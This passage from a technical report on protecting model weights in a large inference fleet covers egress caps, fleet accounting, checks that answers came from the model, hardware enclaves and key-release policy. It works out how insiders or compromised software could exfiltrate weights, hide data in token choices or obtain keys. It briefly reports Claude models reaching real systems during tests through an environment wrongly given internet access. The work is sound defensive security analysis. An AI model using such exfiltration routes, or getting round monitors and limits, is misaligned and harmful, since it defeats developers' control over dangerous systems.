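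There is little public evidence on how long reconstruction takes. A skilled team with the weights and the serving program would probably need days or weeks, though this estimate is not based on measurements. A company that already uses such a layout for speed gets this delay without extra work. Designing one mainly to confuse thieves would make faults harder to diagnose, and it would not slow down an engineer with access to the conversion program.

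### Smaller distilled models

A developer can also distil its strongest model, by training a smaller one on its answers, and serve only the smaller one to customers. Even an operator with full access to the public fleet then cannot take the strongest weights from it, because they are never there.

The strongest model still has to run to produce the training answers, but a few internal hosts can do that work. Because no customer is waiting for a reply, the company can apply the rules for training storage to those hosts.

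This protection leaves customers with a weaker model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has two V4 models that can be compared, Pro with 1.6 trillion weights and Flash with 284 billion. According to DeepSeek, the Pro base model scored 90.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the Flash base model scored 88.7. On the harder MMLU-Pro the gap was wider, 73.5 against 68.3. DeepSeek says the finished Flash model is comparable to Pro in reasoning when given more time to think, but slightly behind on knowledge and the most complex agentic tasks. Flash may not be a distilled copy of Pro, so these figures illustrate the effect of smaller size more than the effect of distillation.

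A developer whose competitors sell their strongest models would probably lose customers this way, especially those who want agents for long, difficult work. A distilled model may still be dangerous, so the developer has to assess it separately before moving the hosts to a lower tier. It is also easier to steal than the original, since a model with 284 billion weights at 4 bits takes up only about 142 GB.

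### Fingerprints for each deployment

A fingerprint is a deliberate mark in a model that its developer can recognise later. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which the developer trains the model to give a particular response to each of a set of secret prompts, called keys. If a model found on the internet gives the expected responses, it is probably a copy. A company that uses different keys for each region can also tell which region the copy came from.

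The method needs many keys because the developer may reveal one each time it proves ownership, and whoever runs the stolen model can then block that key. People who hold copies with different fingerprints can also work together to defeat them. The researchers report that their technique fits about a hundred times as many fingerprints into a model as earlier techniques, with little loss of quality, and that the fingerprints survive further training better.

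Other fingerprints are fragile. *EverTracer* (2025) fine-tuned marked models on three ordinary datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. Afterward, the detection rate for one existing method, HashChain, was close to zero, and another method failed completely on some models. The paper promotes a rival method, but most thieves could afford that much training.

Even a durable fingerprint helps only after the theft, and only if the company can send prompts to the stolen copy. That might be possible if a criminal sells access to the model, but not if an intelligence service runs it on its own network. The fingerprint also identifies only the region the copy came from. In the example company's original arrangement, 60 engineers have root in every region, so knowing the region rules out none of them. With just-in-time access, the company could compare the region with its records of sessions and releases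 and get a much shorter list of suspects.

If the company serves ten regions, it has to create and test ten slightly different versions of every release and record their hashes. It also has to check that each version's fingerprint survives conversion to 8 or 4 bits. If a fault appears in only one region, engineers may have to check whether that region's fingerprint caused it.

### What each format leaves the thief

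The table below combines the measurements above with judgements about cost. The entry for compiled layouts has the weakest evidence.

| Serving copy | What the thief lacks | What the thief still has | Cost to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimiser state | The means to resume the developer's own training run exactly | A model to run and train further | None |
| 8-bit weights | Almost nothing | The model that customers use, at half the 16-bit size | Little or none, and the hosts need less memory |
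| 4-bit weights | Often a few per cent of accuracy, sometimes more on long tasks | A model to run and fine-tune, at a quarter of the 16-bit size | Customers accept at least the same loss, and hosts are cheaper |
| Division over hosts, with operators' rights over all of them | Nothing if the thief is an operator, or the other parts if an outsider breaks into one host | The whole model, or one part | None if the model needs several hosts anyway |
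| Division over hosts, with separate rights for each part | The other parts, unless several engineers work together | One part, which may have little value alone | Several times as many on-call engineers, and separate files and keys |
| Compiled layout | An easily readable file, for a time | All the weights, and usually the program that reads them | None if the layout is there for speed |
| Smaller distilled model | The strongest weights | A weaker model that is easier to move | Lower capability, especially in knowledge and complex agentic work |
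| Fingerprint for each deployment | Nothing, though the company may be able to trace a copy it can query | The whole model | A separate version to build, test and record for each deployment |

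## Limiting how much data can leave the fleet

Copied weights are useful in any serving format, but even a heavily reduced copy of a frontier model is hundreds of gigabytes, while a customer's answer is a few kilobytes. An egress limit, which caps the data that can leave a machine or network in a given time, uses that difference. The company sets the cap high enough for the answers but low enough that copying the weights takes so long that someone should notice. Access rules stop helping once an attacker takes over an approved account or an approved engineer turns dishonest, but the cap still applies to everything the machine sends, whoever is logged in.

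### How long one host would take

The time to copy a model is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a host generates 5,000 tokens a second across all its customers and that each token is about four bytes of text. Its answers total 20 kilobytes a second. If the company caps the host's outgoing data at that rate, a one-terabyte copy of the weights takes 50 million seconds to leave, or about 1.6 years. Without a cap, the copy could leave in about 13 minutes, as fast as a rebuilt host loads the weights.

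The time it takes to copy out a terabyte of weights under a cap depends on what the company counts as normal output. A service that streams its answers usually wraps each small piece of text in labels and connection data. If this brings each token to 200 bytes, the host normally sends one megabyte a second, and a cap at that level would let the terabyte out in under 12 days. The host can instead send bare token numbers to a gateway, a separate machine that turns them into text, adds the wrapping and passes the answer on. A token number from a vocabulary of about 130,000 takes 17 bits, roughly two bytes, so the cap can be about 11 kilobytes a second and the copy takes about three years.

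A one-megabyte image is as large as 250,000 tokens of text, so hosts that generate images, audio or video need much higher caps. That is a reason to keep those hosts separate from the ones that hold the most sensitive text model.

An attacker with access to several hosts can send a different part of the model from each, so an engineer who can reach ten hosts needs 58 days instead of 1.6 years to send out all of it. Per-host caps therefore work best where access rules already limit each engineer to one host at a time.

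### Where the cap sits and who can raise it

The host's own operating system is the wrong place to cap outbound data, even though it is the easiest, because anyone with root can remove the cap. A network card with its own processor can enforce the limit if it takes its settings only from a separate management network. The switch that connects the machines in a rack can also enforce it, even on machines whose network cards have been tampered with. All network traffic leaving the site passes through the gateway at its boundary, so a cap there also covers equipment that nobody remembered to cap. But the gateway has to allow the combined output of every host, so on its own it would let one host use the whole site's allowance.

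Limiting outgoing data is harder when several hosts share a model. The hosts exchange intermediate results at far higher data rates than they send answers, so a tight cap on every connection would stop the model from running. The cap therefore has to apply to traffic leaving the group, while traffic inside it stays unrestricted. A sensible arrangement uses two limits, one around each group and one at the site boundary, enforced by different equipment.

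If on-call engineers can raise a cap, a thief who takes over one of their accounts can raise it and then copy the weights. The settings of the cards, switches and gateways and the list of destinations hosts may send data to belong in the top tier with the signing and release systems, because no one may control a higher tier from a lower one. The people who can change either should not also have root on the hosts. Raising a cap should take two of them, but lowering one can be easier because the worst result is an outage.

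If the cap is set at the hosts' peak output rather than their average, no one has to raise it when traffic is high. But when the hosts run at half their peak, a thief can use the other half of the cap without delaying any customers.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use weapons such as biological ones. It applied them as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists egress bandwidth controls first among the main additions. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the weights. The report calls them more experimental than the other additions, most of which follow common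 practice elsewhere. Anthropic said that security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use points to a possible theft.

Anthropic described this first version as "preliminary". It expected to lower the limits over time until getting the weights out undetected would be very difficult even for an attacker who had compromised much else. It reported that setting limits had already improved detection, because its staff had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. It also saw the controls as preparation for a time when it might have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

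Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses across its security controls as remaining work. Exceptions especially weaken a cap on outgoing data, because the whole model could leave through a single uncapped route.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes network-level limits that make moving "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. A thief could shorten the delay by taking a reduced copy. The report also lists technical restrictions that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. These matter because a host in a rented data centre may have a very fast connection to the provider's storage service, and a cap on internet traffic alone would not cover a copy sent there.

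Anthropic also does not claim in the report that its defences would stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. By that definition, all 60 on-call engineers at the example company are sophisticated insiders. A well-placed cap would still slow them down as much as anyone else.

The newest account, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026), followed incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems during security tests because a third-party test environment had internet access by mistake. Anthropic said its internal security played no part in those incidents. The improvements it reported, most of which came from an effort that began in April, include setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Such a block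 restricts where data can go, but an inference host also needs a cap on how much can leave, because its answers have to go out by some route.

None of these accounts gives a rate, identifies the equipment that enforces it, or says who may raise it. An outsider therefore cannot calculate how long it would take to steal model weights from Anthropic's fleet.

### The hardware cap in the draft SL5 Standard

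Control SC-7(10) of the draft SL5 Standard, "Prevent Exfiltration", requires hardware that limits the outbound flow from each isolated Weight Enclave. The company sets the limit according to the size of the model and the attackers it expects, so that removing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. Thiergart and colleagues also want bandwidth accounting, traffic analysis and monitoring for hidden messages, but the limit has to hold even when those fail and nobody notices the attempt. They list the specific thresholds as an open question.

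This control assumes that protected models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. A company's internal use easily meets this condition. If 1,000 employees each need a megabyte of text a day from the model (an invented figure, and a generous one at 250,000 tokens each), a gigabyte crosses the boundary daily. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 days.

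Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to keep the outputs small. A company can place systems that need a lot of the model's data inside the enclave, so that their traffic never reaches the boundary. It can summarise results before they leave and remove thinking tokens, the working notes a model writes before its answer. It can also have the protected model write only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave then carry out.

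A public fleet does not satisfy the assumption. Two thousand hosts that each send 20 kilobytes a second together send 40 megabytes a second. That required output comes to about 3.5 terabytes a day, more than three times the size of the model. The table shows how long copies of different sizes would take to send at these rates. The smallest size is that of the most reduced copy of Kimi K2 Thinking in the volunteer's collection, and it is unclear how much of the model's ability survives at that size.

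| Size of the copy | One host at its normal output | 2,000 hosts at their normal output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (8 bits per weight) | 1.6 years | 7 hours |
| 0.5 TB (4 bits) | 9.5 months | 3.5 hours |
| 0.235 TB (smallest volunteer copy) | 4.5 months | 1.6 hours |

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the fastest kind of theft as one in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. Each server would have to send only 100 megabytes, which takes 83 minutes at 20 kilobytes a second, and none would exceed its cap.

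The thief can finish in seven hours only by replacing every answer, which customers would notice at once. If the hosts run at half their peak and the thief uses only the spare capacity, copying the terabyte out takes about 14 hours. Removing thinking tokens from the output also slows the theft. Where four-fifths of the output is reasoning that customers never see, the company can cut the caps to a fifth and stretch seven hours to 35. None of this comes close to the margin that SC-7(10) needs, and the draft calls for alternative controls in such cases without specifying them. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a list of project ideas from a leadership incubator, says that new network protocols for inference servers still need to be designed.

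Caps on individual hosts are still worthwhile because they force a thief who could otherwise copy the weights from one machine within minutes to use hundreds of machines. People with root across the fleet, people who can install software on every host, and outsiders who can exploit a flaw present on all of them could still do it.

### Accounting across the fleet

To catch a theft spread over many hosts, the company has to compare the total data they send with the total they should have sent. It already has most of the numbers, because the gateway counts tokens to bill customers and the network equipment counts bytes. The hosts' own counts are unreliable because anyone with root access can falsify them. If the switches count 41 megabytes a second leaving the hosts and the answers reaching the gateway account for only 40, the other megabyte a second is going somewhere else.

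The comparison has to be precise. For the smallest copy in the table to take at least 30 days to leave, unexplained traffic across the whole fleet must stay below about 90 kilobytes a second, or 0.2% of normal output. If retries and dropped connections routinely make the company's two counts differ by 1%, it would miss a leak that could remove that copy in less than a week. The company would have to explain most of that difference before relying on the totals.

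A thief can avoid a mismatch by sending the data through the gateway as if it were answers, but then the thief needs customer accounts to receive it. A terabyte at four bytes a token is 250 billion tokens, which would cost $2.5 million at a hypothetical price of $10 per million. The thief could spread the purchases over many accounts, but each would show heavy use, and the company can limit each account. Rinberg and colleagues assume a stricter rule, under which a message may leave the data centre only if the company can match it to a customer's request. That rule blocks the simplest way of sending extra data and leaves only the answers themselves to carry it.

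Someone also has to act on an alarm. A fleet-wide theft that takes seven hours could finish overnight, before a security team reads its alerts the next morning. An automatic response could halve every cap at once instead of shutting down the service. This would slow customers down at busy times but double the time available to find the cause.

### Separating the bulk transfers

Releases, logs and copies between regions can each move many times more data than the model's answers, so a data limit high enough to allow them would also let the weights out.

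A new release sends one terabyte to each of 2,000 hosts, or two petabytes in total. The hosts only receive this traffic, so capping what they send does not slow the release. Engineers can speed up a release by letting hosts pass the files to one another, but this makes a cap harder to apply because every host must then be allowed to send out the whole model. If the company wants that speed, it can confine the exchange to one site and have hosts forward only files that are still encrypted. The storage that feeds the release also has to send the weights out in bulk, so it needs its own network path that leads only to the hosts, opens for an approved release and closes afterwards. Each host needs one download, so a 2,001st should raise an alarm.

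Replication between regions looks even more like theft, since a complete copy leaves a site over a long-distance link. A limit on volume can't distinguish the two, so the company has to rely on the destination and the file instead. The replication path should connect only buckets in the inventory and accept only encrypted files whose hashes the release system has recorded, and opening it should require two approvals. A company that releases to ten regions every two weeks would make nine transfers per release, few enough for people to check each one. The draft Standard's solution, encrypted physical media, removes the network path but would probably be too slow for a public service that has to fix faults quickly.

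Logs flow continuously, so nobody can approve them one at a time. If each host writes 200 kilobytes of logs a second, ten times the volume of its answers, a thief who could hide weights in the logs would need 58 days to get them out through one host, or 42 minutes through all 2,000. Much of this volume is unnecessary because the gateway already handles each request and answer and can record them, so the host need not send them again. The remaining logs are mostly measurements in fixed fields, which a collector inside the boundary can combine into totals for each group of hosts before anything leaves. Memory dumps should stay on the host anyway, and sending the dump of a single accelerator would use up 58 days of the host's allowance.

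Each of these flows then has its own path and limit. When a host reaches its cap, an engineer can investigate by looking at one kind of traffic, and the accounting compares answers only with other answers.

### Checking that the answers came from the model

A thief who controls the inference software can also hide data in the answers by steering the model's choice of words. The text still reads normally and the byte counts match. Research on detecting this relies on the company's ability to rerun its own model. The serving software picks each token using random numbers derived from a starting value called a seed. A trusted server with the same request, seed and weights should pick nearly the same tokens, so unexplained differences suggest that someone has interfered.

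Rinberg and colleagues propose that the gateway log every request, answer and seed, and that an isolated server check a random sample. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the server can process a finished text in one pass. They tested the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest, they estimate that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the output's capacity. In their example of a one-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The example company sends more traffic, so the same 200-fold slowdown would lengthen the theft from seven hours to about 58 days, and the smallest copy would still get out in two weeks.

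These figures hold only if the verification server is uncompromised, the logs resist tampering, the thief cannot predict which answers the server will check, and data has no other way out of the host. The verification server also holds a copy of the weights, so it belongs in the inventory and in the top tier.

Small numerical differences between machines make the comparison difficult. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatched token in 41% to 87% of normal answers, depending on the model. When they set the 2025 detector to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, it raised false alarms on nearly every stream of normal traffic and missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed. The 2025 work had left open how to combine results over time, so this tested one way to use the detector.

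The paper's own method combines weak evidence from many answers and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, provided that normal traffic stays like the traffic used to calibrate it. It caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seed used to pick tokens, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Thieves who knew the seed could hide better. On one model the method caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token every time, but on another it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token within the test's 250 answers. An operator with root on a host that picks the tokens could presumably read the seed, so the results for thieves who know it are the relevant ones here. The company would also have to recalibrate after changes to its serving software, which in many fleets means every few weeks.

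At 0.030 bits per token, the example fleet would need about ten months to leak a terabyte, which is long enough for the model to lose much of its value. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that such rates do not protect small secrets. A 256-bit decryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, which one host generates in under two seconds. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights, for example from a stolen backup, would need only that key to decrypt them.

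## Hardware enclaves and the release of decryption keys

A decryption key is small enough to get past any practical limit on outgoing traffic, so a company also has to control who receives one. On an ordinary host, the key service gives the key to a service account, and anyone with root on the host can act as that account. With a hardware enclave, the key service releases the key only to specific software running on genuine hardware. Engineers with root on the host can start and stop that software, but they can't read the memory where it decrypts the weights.

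### How a processor shuts out its own administrators

Many servers run a program called a hypervisor, which divides one machine into several virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. Normally the hypervisor and the host's root user can read the memory of every virtual machine. Recent server processors can isolate a virtual machine from the rest of the host, using a feature that Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that it generates itself and never gives to any software, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only encrypted data. The processor also switches off the debugging features that would let an administrator watch the program run. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine, and it is the most common kind of hardware enclave for AI models.

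This isolation would achieve little if an engineer could run their own software in an enclave and use it to request the key. The processor therefore also computes a hash of the enclave's software at start-up, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the chip's maker certified. Anyone with the maker's public certificates can check this signed statement, called an attestation.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

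Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reference design for releasing a key to an enclave. It works as follows, with the measuring step added.

1. The company encrypts the serving copy with a data key. The key service then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the service. The encrypted files and the encrypted data key can sit in an ordinary storage bucket.
2. The host starts the enclave from its image, and the processor measures the image.
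3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and obtains an attestation that contains both the measurement and the public key.
4. The enclave sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the key service.
5. The key service checks that the signature is genuine and that the measurement is on its list of approved images.
6. If both checks pass, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's temporary public key and sends it back.
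7. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key, fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them in its own memory.

Every message passes through the host, because the enclave has no other connection to the outside. An engineer with root can delay or block the messages but can't read them. To stop someone from reusing an old attestation, the key service can send a fresh random number that the enclave must include in its answer.

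The enclave's program contains no secrets, since anyone with the image can take it apart. The company can therefore show the code to outside reviewers without exposing a model. One well-designed program can also load many models, so it may need few changes.

### Extending the enclave to the accelerators

The processor's enclave protects the weights only until they are sent to the accelerators, where most of the computing happens. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the company can either use accelerators with their own protections or attach an ordinary accelerator to the enclave so that nothing else on the host can use it. They warn that the second approach is not fully secure, partly because the data travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

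Nvidia's recent data-centre accelerators have their own protections, which Nvidia calls confidential computing mode. The accelerator starts in a protected state, blocks the host from reading its memory and signs its own attestation. It then sets up an encrypted connection with the confidential virtual machine. In the Blackwell generation, accelerators on the same host also encrypt the traffic between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the weights in the accelerator's own memory as encrypted, while *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that the accelerator only blocks access to them. The difference matters mainly if someone can tamper with the hardware.

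Nvidia's *Architecture Summary*, part of a reference architecture for confidential serving, describes much the same sequence. The model's owner supplies a hardened image and encrypted weights. The machine operator launches the image, and a key-release service sends the model key only after checking the attestation. The whole serving program, such as vLLM, runs inside the confidential virtual machine because every component that touches unencrypted weights has to be inside.

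Nvidia wrote this architecture for developers who want to place their models on customers' own machines. The customer runs the hosts and the developer controls the key, so different companies hold the two roles. A developer that runs its own fleet holds both, so it has to assign them to different people with different accounts. The enclave does not protect the weights from an on-call engineer who can also change the rules for releasing keys.

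Some developers already sell models protected this way. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI as using Blackwell's confidential mode to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a similar service, in which Intel's attestation service checks the evidence so that customers don't have to rely on Cohere's assurance. Both are vendors' accounts, and neither concerns a large public fleet.

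### Accelerators without a confidential mode

Developers that use several kinds of chip can't assume that all of them support confidential computing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) said that not all accelerators fully supported it, but did not name the ones that fell short. Among the chips Anthropic uses, Nvidia's have supported it only since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) notes that Google and Apple both mention enclaves on GPUs or on TPUs, Google's own accelerators, in their designs for private AI services, but it calls support on accelerators less mature than on CPUs. Neither source establishes whether Amazon's chips support confidential computing.

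Anthropic was exploring a design for chips that don't fully support hardware enclaves. A small trusted program called the loader runs in its own virtual machine and is the only software that handles unencrypted weights. It decrypts data, passes it to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. Most of the serving software stays outside and treats the loader as a "virtual accelerator". The loader runs only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed after review by several engineers. In principle, engineers can then change the rest of the serving software as often as they like without endangering the weights.

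The hypervisor, not encrypted memory, separates this loader from the rest of the host. Anthropic said it would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building until hardware support improved. It also said the work was at an early stage and did not commit to any product, so the post doesn't show that the fleet runs this way today.

In a mixed fleet, a model is only as safe as its least protected copy. If the example company serves the same model from 1,500 hosts with enclaves and 500 without, anyone with root on one of the 500 can still read the weights. The company could serve its most sensitive model only from the 1,500, but would then lose a quarter of its capacity for that model.

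### The cost in speed

The accelerator calculates at almost full speed in confidential mode. Yin and Wang measured 99.8% of the normal rate for matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B300. Communication is slower because the host has to encrypt every instruction and all the data it sends to the accelerator.

On the B200, the previous chip in the same generation, Asad and Grunseid found that starting one calculation took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. The vLLM serving program issued about 185 instructions to start calculations at each step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. The model generated a third fewer tokens. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of this delay, and a host that handles more requests in each step spreads it over more tokens.

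The table compares throughput, the number of tokens generated per second, with the mode on and off.

| Test | Loss of throughput | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, 8 billion weights, unmodified software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, 72 billion weights, patched software | About 1%, and 6.5% in the worst case | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, 229 billion weights, tuned software | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
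| Eight B200s, same model and software | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, same model, answers of only 256 tokens | About 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B300, 27 billion weights, default software | 21% | Yin and Wang |
| One B300, same model, one scheduling option switched off | 9% | Yin and Wang |

Encrypting the traffic between accelerators that share a model also reduced the speed of their connections by 10% to 18%. Using fewer accelerators for each copy of the model reduces this overhead, and four B200s delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. The overhead is larger for short answers because the accelerators exchange most of their data while processing the request.

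Both teams work for companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, and Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs on borrowed hardware. The teams agree, however, that default software loses a great deal of performance and that engineers can recover much of it. Tests on older chips are consistent with this. *EnclaveX* (2026), for example, found that the penalty on one H200 shrank as requests became longer and more numerous.

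To do the work of 2,000 hosts, the example company would have to buy about 62 extra hosts at a 3% loss and about 857 at a 30% loss. A company that turned on the mode without adapting its software could reasonably conclude that it could not afford enclaves.

These tests all ran on one host. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, so the example company's one-terabyte model would fit. A model with 2.8 trillion weights would need several hosts, because even at 4 bits it takes up 1.4 terabytes and leaves almost no room for customers' requests. Neither team measured serving across hosts, which Asad and Grunseid expect to be harder in confidential mode, so the overhead for the largest models is unknown.

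Loading a model also takes longer. With the default loader, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model onto one confidential accelerator. A loader they wrote for the purpose took 8.4 seconds. At the default loader's rate, one terabyte would take about 75 minutes through a single accelerator, or a little under ten minutes if eight loaded their shares at once. Rebuilding a host took 20 minutes in the earlier example, so a slow loader could noticeably lengthen an outage.

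Performance engineers also lose some of their tools in confidential mode. Nvidia's profiler stops tracing the accelerator, and the chip no longer gives reliable fine-grained timings. Both restrictions are deliberate, because such measurements can reveal what is in protected memory. Asad and Grunseid had to switch the accelerator to debug mode to time individual instructions. Engineers can do that safely on a host that has only random weights.

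### Who can still take the weights

The most direct remaining route to the weights is through the key service's policy, which lists the images, and sometimes the accounts, that may use the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who may edit that policy can technically decrypt the model. Someone who adds their own account to it can ask the service to decrypt the weights without using an enclave. So can anyone who takes over the administrator's account or decides who the administrators are. The enclaves on the hosts keep working normally, and their attestations remain valid. Anthropic similarly wrote that the decision to trust an environment "ultimately rests on the keyserver".

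A company can make this route harder to use by requiring two people to approve every change to the policy and alerting the security team to each one. It can also delay each change by a day, as RAND suggests for sensitive code at SL4. The service should also refuse every request that comes from a person's account.

#### Writers, builders and signers of the image

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. If an approved image contains code that copies the weights out, the key service will still give it the key. The engineers who write the image, the people who run its build system and the people who add its measurement to the approved list can therefore all obtain the weights. So can someone who tampers with an outside library that the image includes. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious image from the model's owner among the threats its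 design doesn't stop, and Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* makes that owner responsible for hardening the image.

Code review deals with part of this problem, but a compromised build system can add something that no reviewer saw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that a second party build the image from the same source and compare the results. That works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces exactly the same file. Otherwise, specialists can compare the finished program with the source, which is slower and less certain. A smaller image makes either method easier. Nvidia's architecture puts the whole serving program and its libraries in the image, while Anthropic's loader would leave most of that outside.

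#### Debug mode and old images

Some enclaves can run in a debug mode that lets an administrator look inside. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, if an enclave in debug mode can obtain the key, someone can probably decrypt the weights outside an enclave too. The key service should not release the real model's key to any enclave in debug mode. Engineers have good reasons to use debug mode, so they need a separate key that decrypts only test models.

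Old images are a subtler danger. The release system's list of withdrawn versions stops engineers from redeploying an image with a known flaw, but someone with root on a host can start that image there directly. If its measurement is still on the approved list, the key service will send it the key, and the attacker can exploit the flaw. If the example company releases a new image every two weeks and never removes one, its approved list will contain 26 images after a year, and the key service will send the key to any of them. A sensible list holds the current image and perhaps the one before it. If someone finds a flaw in the earlier image, the company has to remove it from the list and can no longer roll back to it.

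Gloria Z argues that once a chipmaker fixes a flaw in the software built into its chips, everyone should immediately treat machines with the earlier version as insecure. A fleet can't comply on the first day, because RAND's SL3 deadline allows a week for even a critical update to reach every host. Removing an old version from the approved list affects only later requests for keys, so an enclave that is already running keeps the weights it has decrypted until someone restarts it.

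#### Gaps in what the hardware measures

The measurement may also omit settings that affect a program's behaviour. Gloria Z cites the security firm Trail of Bits, which audited WhatsApp's enclave design and drew attention to such settings. A host administrator who controls one could weaken an approved image without changing its measurement. One remedy is to put the settings in a file, include the file's hash in the measurement and have the first program that runs enforce them.

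Yin and Wang found a larger gap on hosts with eight B300s. Software on the host, outside the enclave, decides how the switches connect the accelerators, and the enclave's attestation doesn't cover that software or its settings. The accelerators encrypt their traffic, so a wrong connection should not by itself reveal the weights. But the company has to trust whoever runs that software, which it doesn't have to do with a single accelerator.

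#### Customers' requests and chip makers

Enclaves offer limited protection against attacks by customers. In Nvidia's architecture, the program that processes requests runs inside the confidential virtual machine with the weights, so an attacker who breaks in through a malformed request can still read them. The enclave also prevents the host's security software from detecting the attack. Nvidia lists vulnerable inference code among the threats its design does not cover. A loader like Anthropic's would help, because the software that decodes requests runs outside the loader. Without such a loader, the company depends on its egress limits. Anthropic has suggested adding an egress limit at the loader itself.

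These checks all assume that the chip makers are honest. Whoever controls the certificates of Intel, AMD or Nvidia could, in principle, approve false attestations for hardware that doesn't exist. If the key service requires valid attestations from both the processor and the accelerator, and they come from different makers, compromising one maker should not be enough to obtain the decryption keys. Nvidia's design also doesn't cover physical attacks, which would mainly come from the compute provider's staff.

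### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The easiest is the cloud provider's own service, which may already be able to check that provider's enclaves. But the key and the encrypted weights are then in the same cloud account. An attacker who gains administrator access to that account can find both and decrypt the weights after one policy change. The cloud provider could do the same.

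The company can instead run a key service on its own machine, perhaps with another provider or in its own building. This puts the policy out of reach of the cloud account's administrators and anyone who takes over that account. The paper's claim that this removes the risk of an attacker editing the policy is too strong, because somebody administers the new machine as well. The company also has to secure the connection to the service, protect the keys and write code that checks attestations correctly. A mistake in that code could make the service accept a false enclave. A developer with three kinds of chip might need to check three kinds of attestation.

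The third place is inside the enclave, where the key is created and never leaves, so no administrator can hand it to someone else. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively include this arrangement. It is also the hardest to build. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so at least one must keep running with the key in memory. If every enclave with the key stops at once, the key is lost, and the company would have to encrypt the serving copy again from the checkpoint and send it to all 2,000 hosts, which takes hours.

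| Place | Who can still change who gets the key | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's key service | The developer's cloud administrators and the provider | Little to build, but the key sits beside the encrypted weights |
| Developer's own machine | The developer's key administrators | A secure service and correct attestation checks, which the developer must build and keep running |
| Inside the enclave | The people who write and sign the enclave's image | The same engineering, and a key that disappears if all the enclaves stop |

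In a fleet of 2,000 hosts, enclaves that hold the key would have to pass it to newly started enclaves after checking their attestations. The rule for admitting a new enclave would then be part of the image. Moving the key service into the enclave would therefore shift control over key release from the people who edit the policy to the people who sign the image.

A public fleet also needs the key service at all hours, because a host cannot restart without it. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline until someone needs it. That suits a model for internal research, but not a public fleet, whose hosts may fail at night. Such a fleet can rely on the log instead. On an ordinary day the example company rebuilds about ten hosts, so the key service should receive about ten requests. The security team can match each one to a rebuild and investigate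 any left over. A release adds 2,000 requests.

The service should also use a different key for each version of the model, so that a leaked key exposes only one version. A thief may keep an encrypted copy for years in the hope of obtaining its key.

### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

The attackers considered in the SL5 draft could plausibly defeat the protections on current accelerators, so Thiergart and colleagues ask for stronger ones. Their central idea is that the accelerator should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the whole host, including its processor.

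| Control in the draft | What the accelerator must do |
|---|---|
| SC-49, separation | Decide for itself which memory the host may read, with no way for the host to override it |
| SC-28(3), keys | Keep its keys in a secure store that the host can't reach |
| IA-3, identity | Prove its identity and software to others, and check other accelerators before exchanging data with them |
| SC-8(1), encryption | Encrypt all traffic between chips, and decrypt incoming data only after cutting off the host's access |
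| SI-7(10), firmware | Run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed |
| SI-7(15), code | Run only signed programs, and prevent their combination from leaking data |

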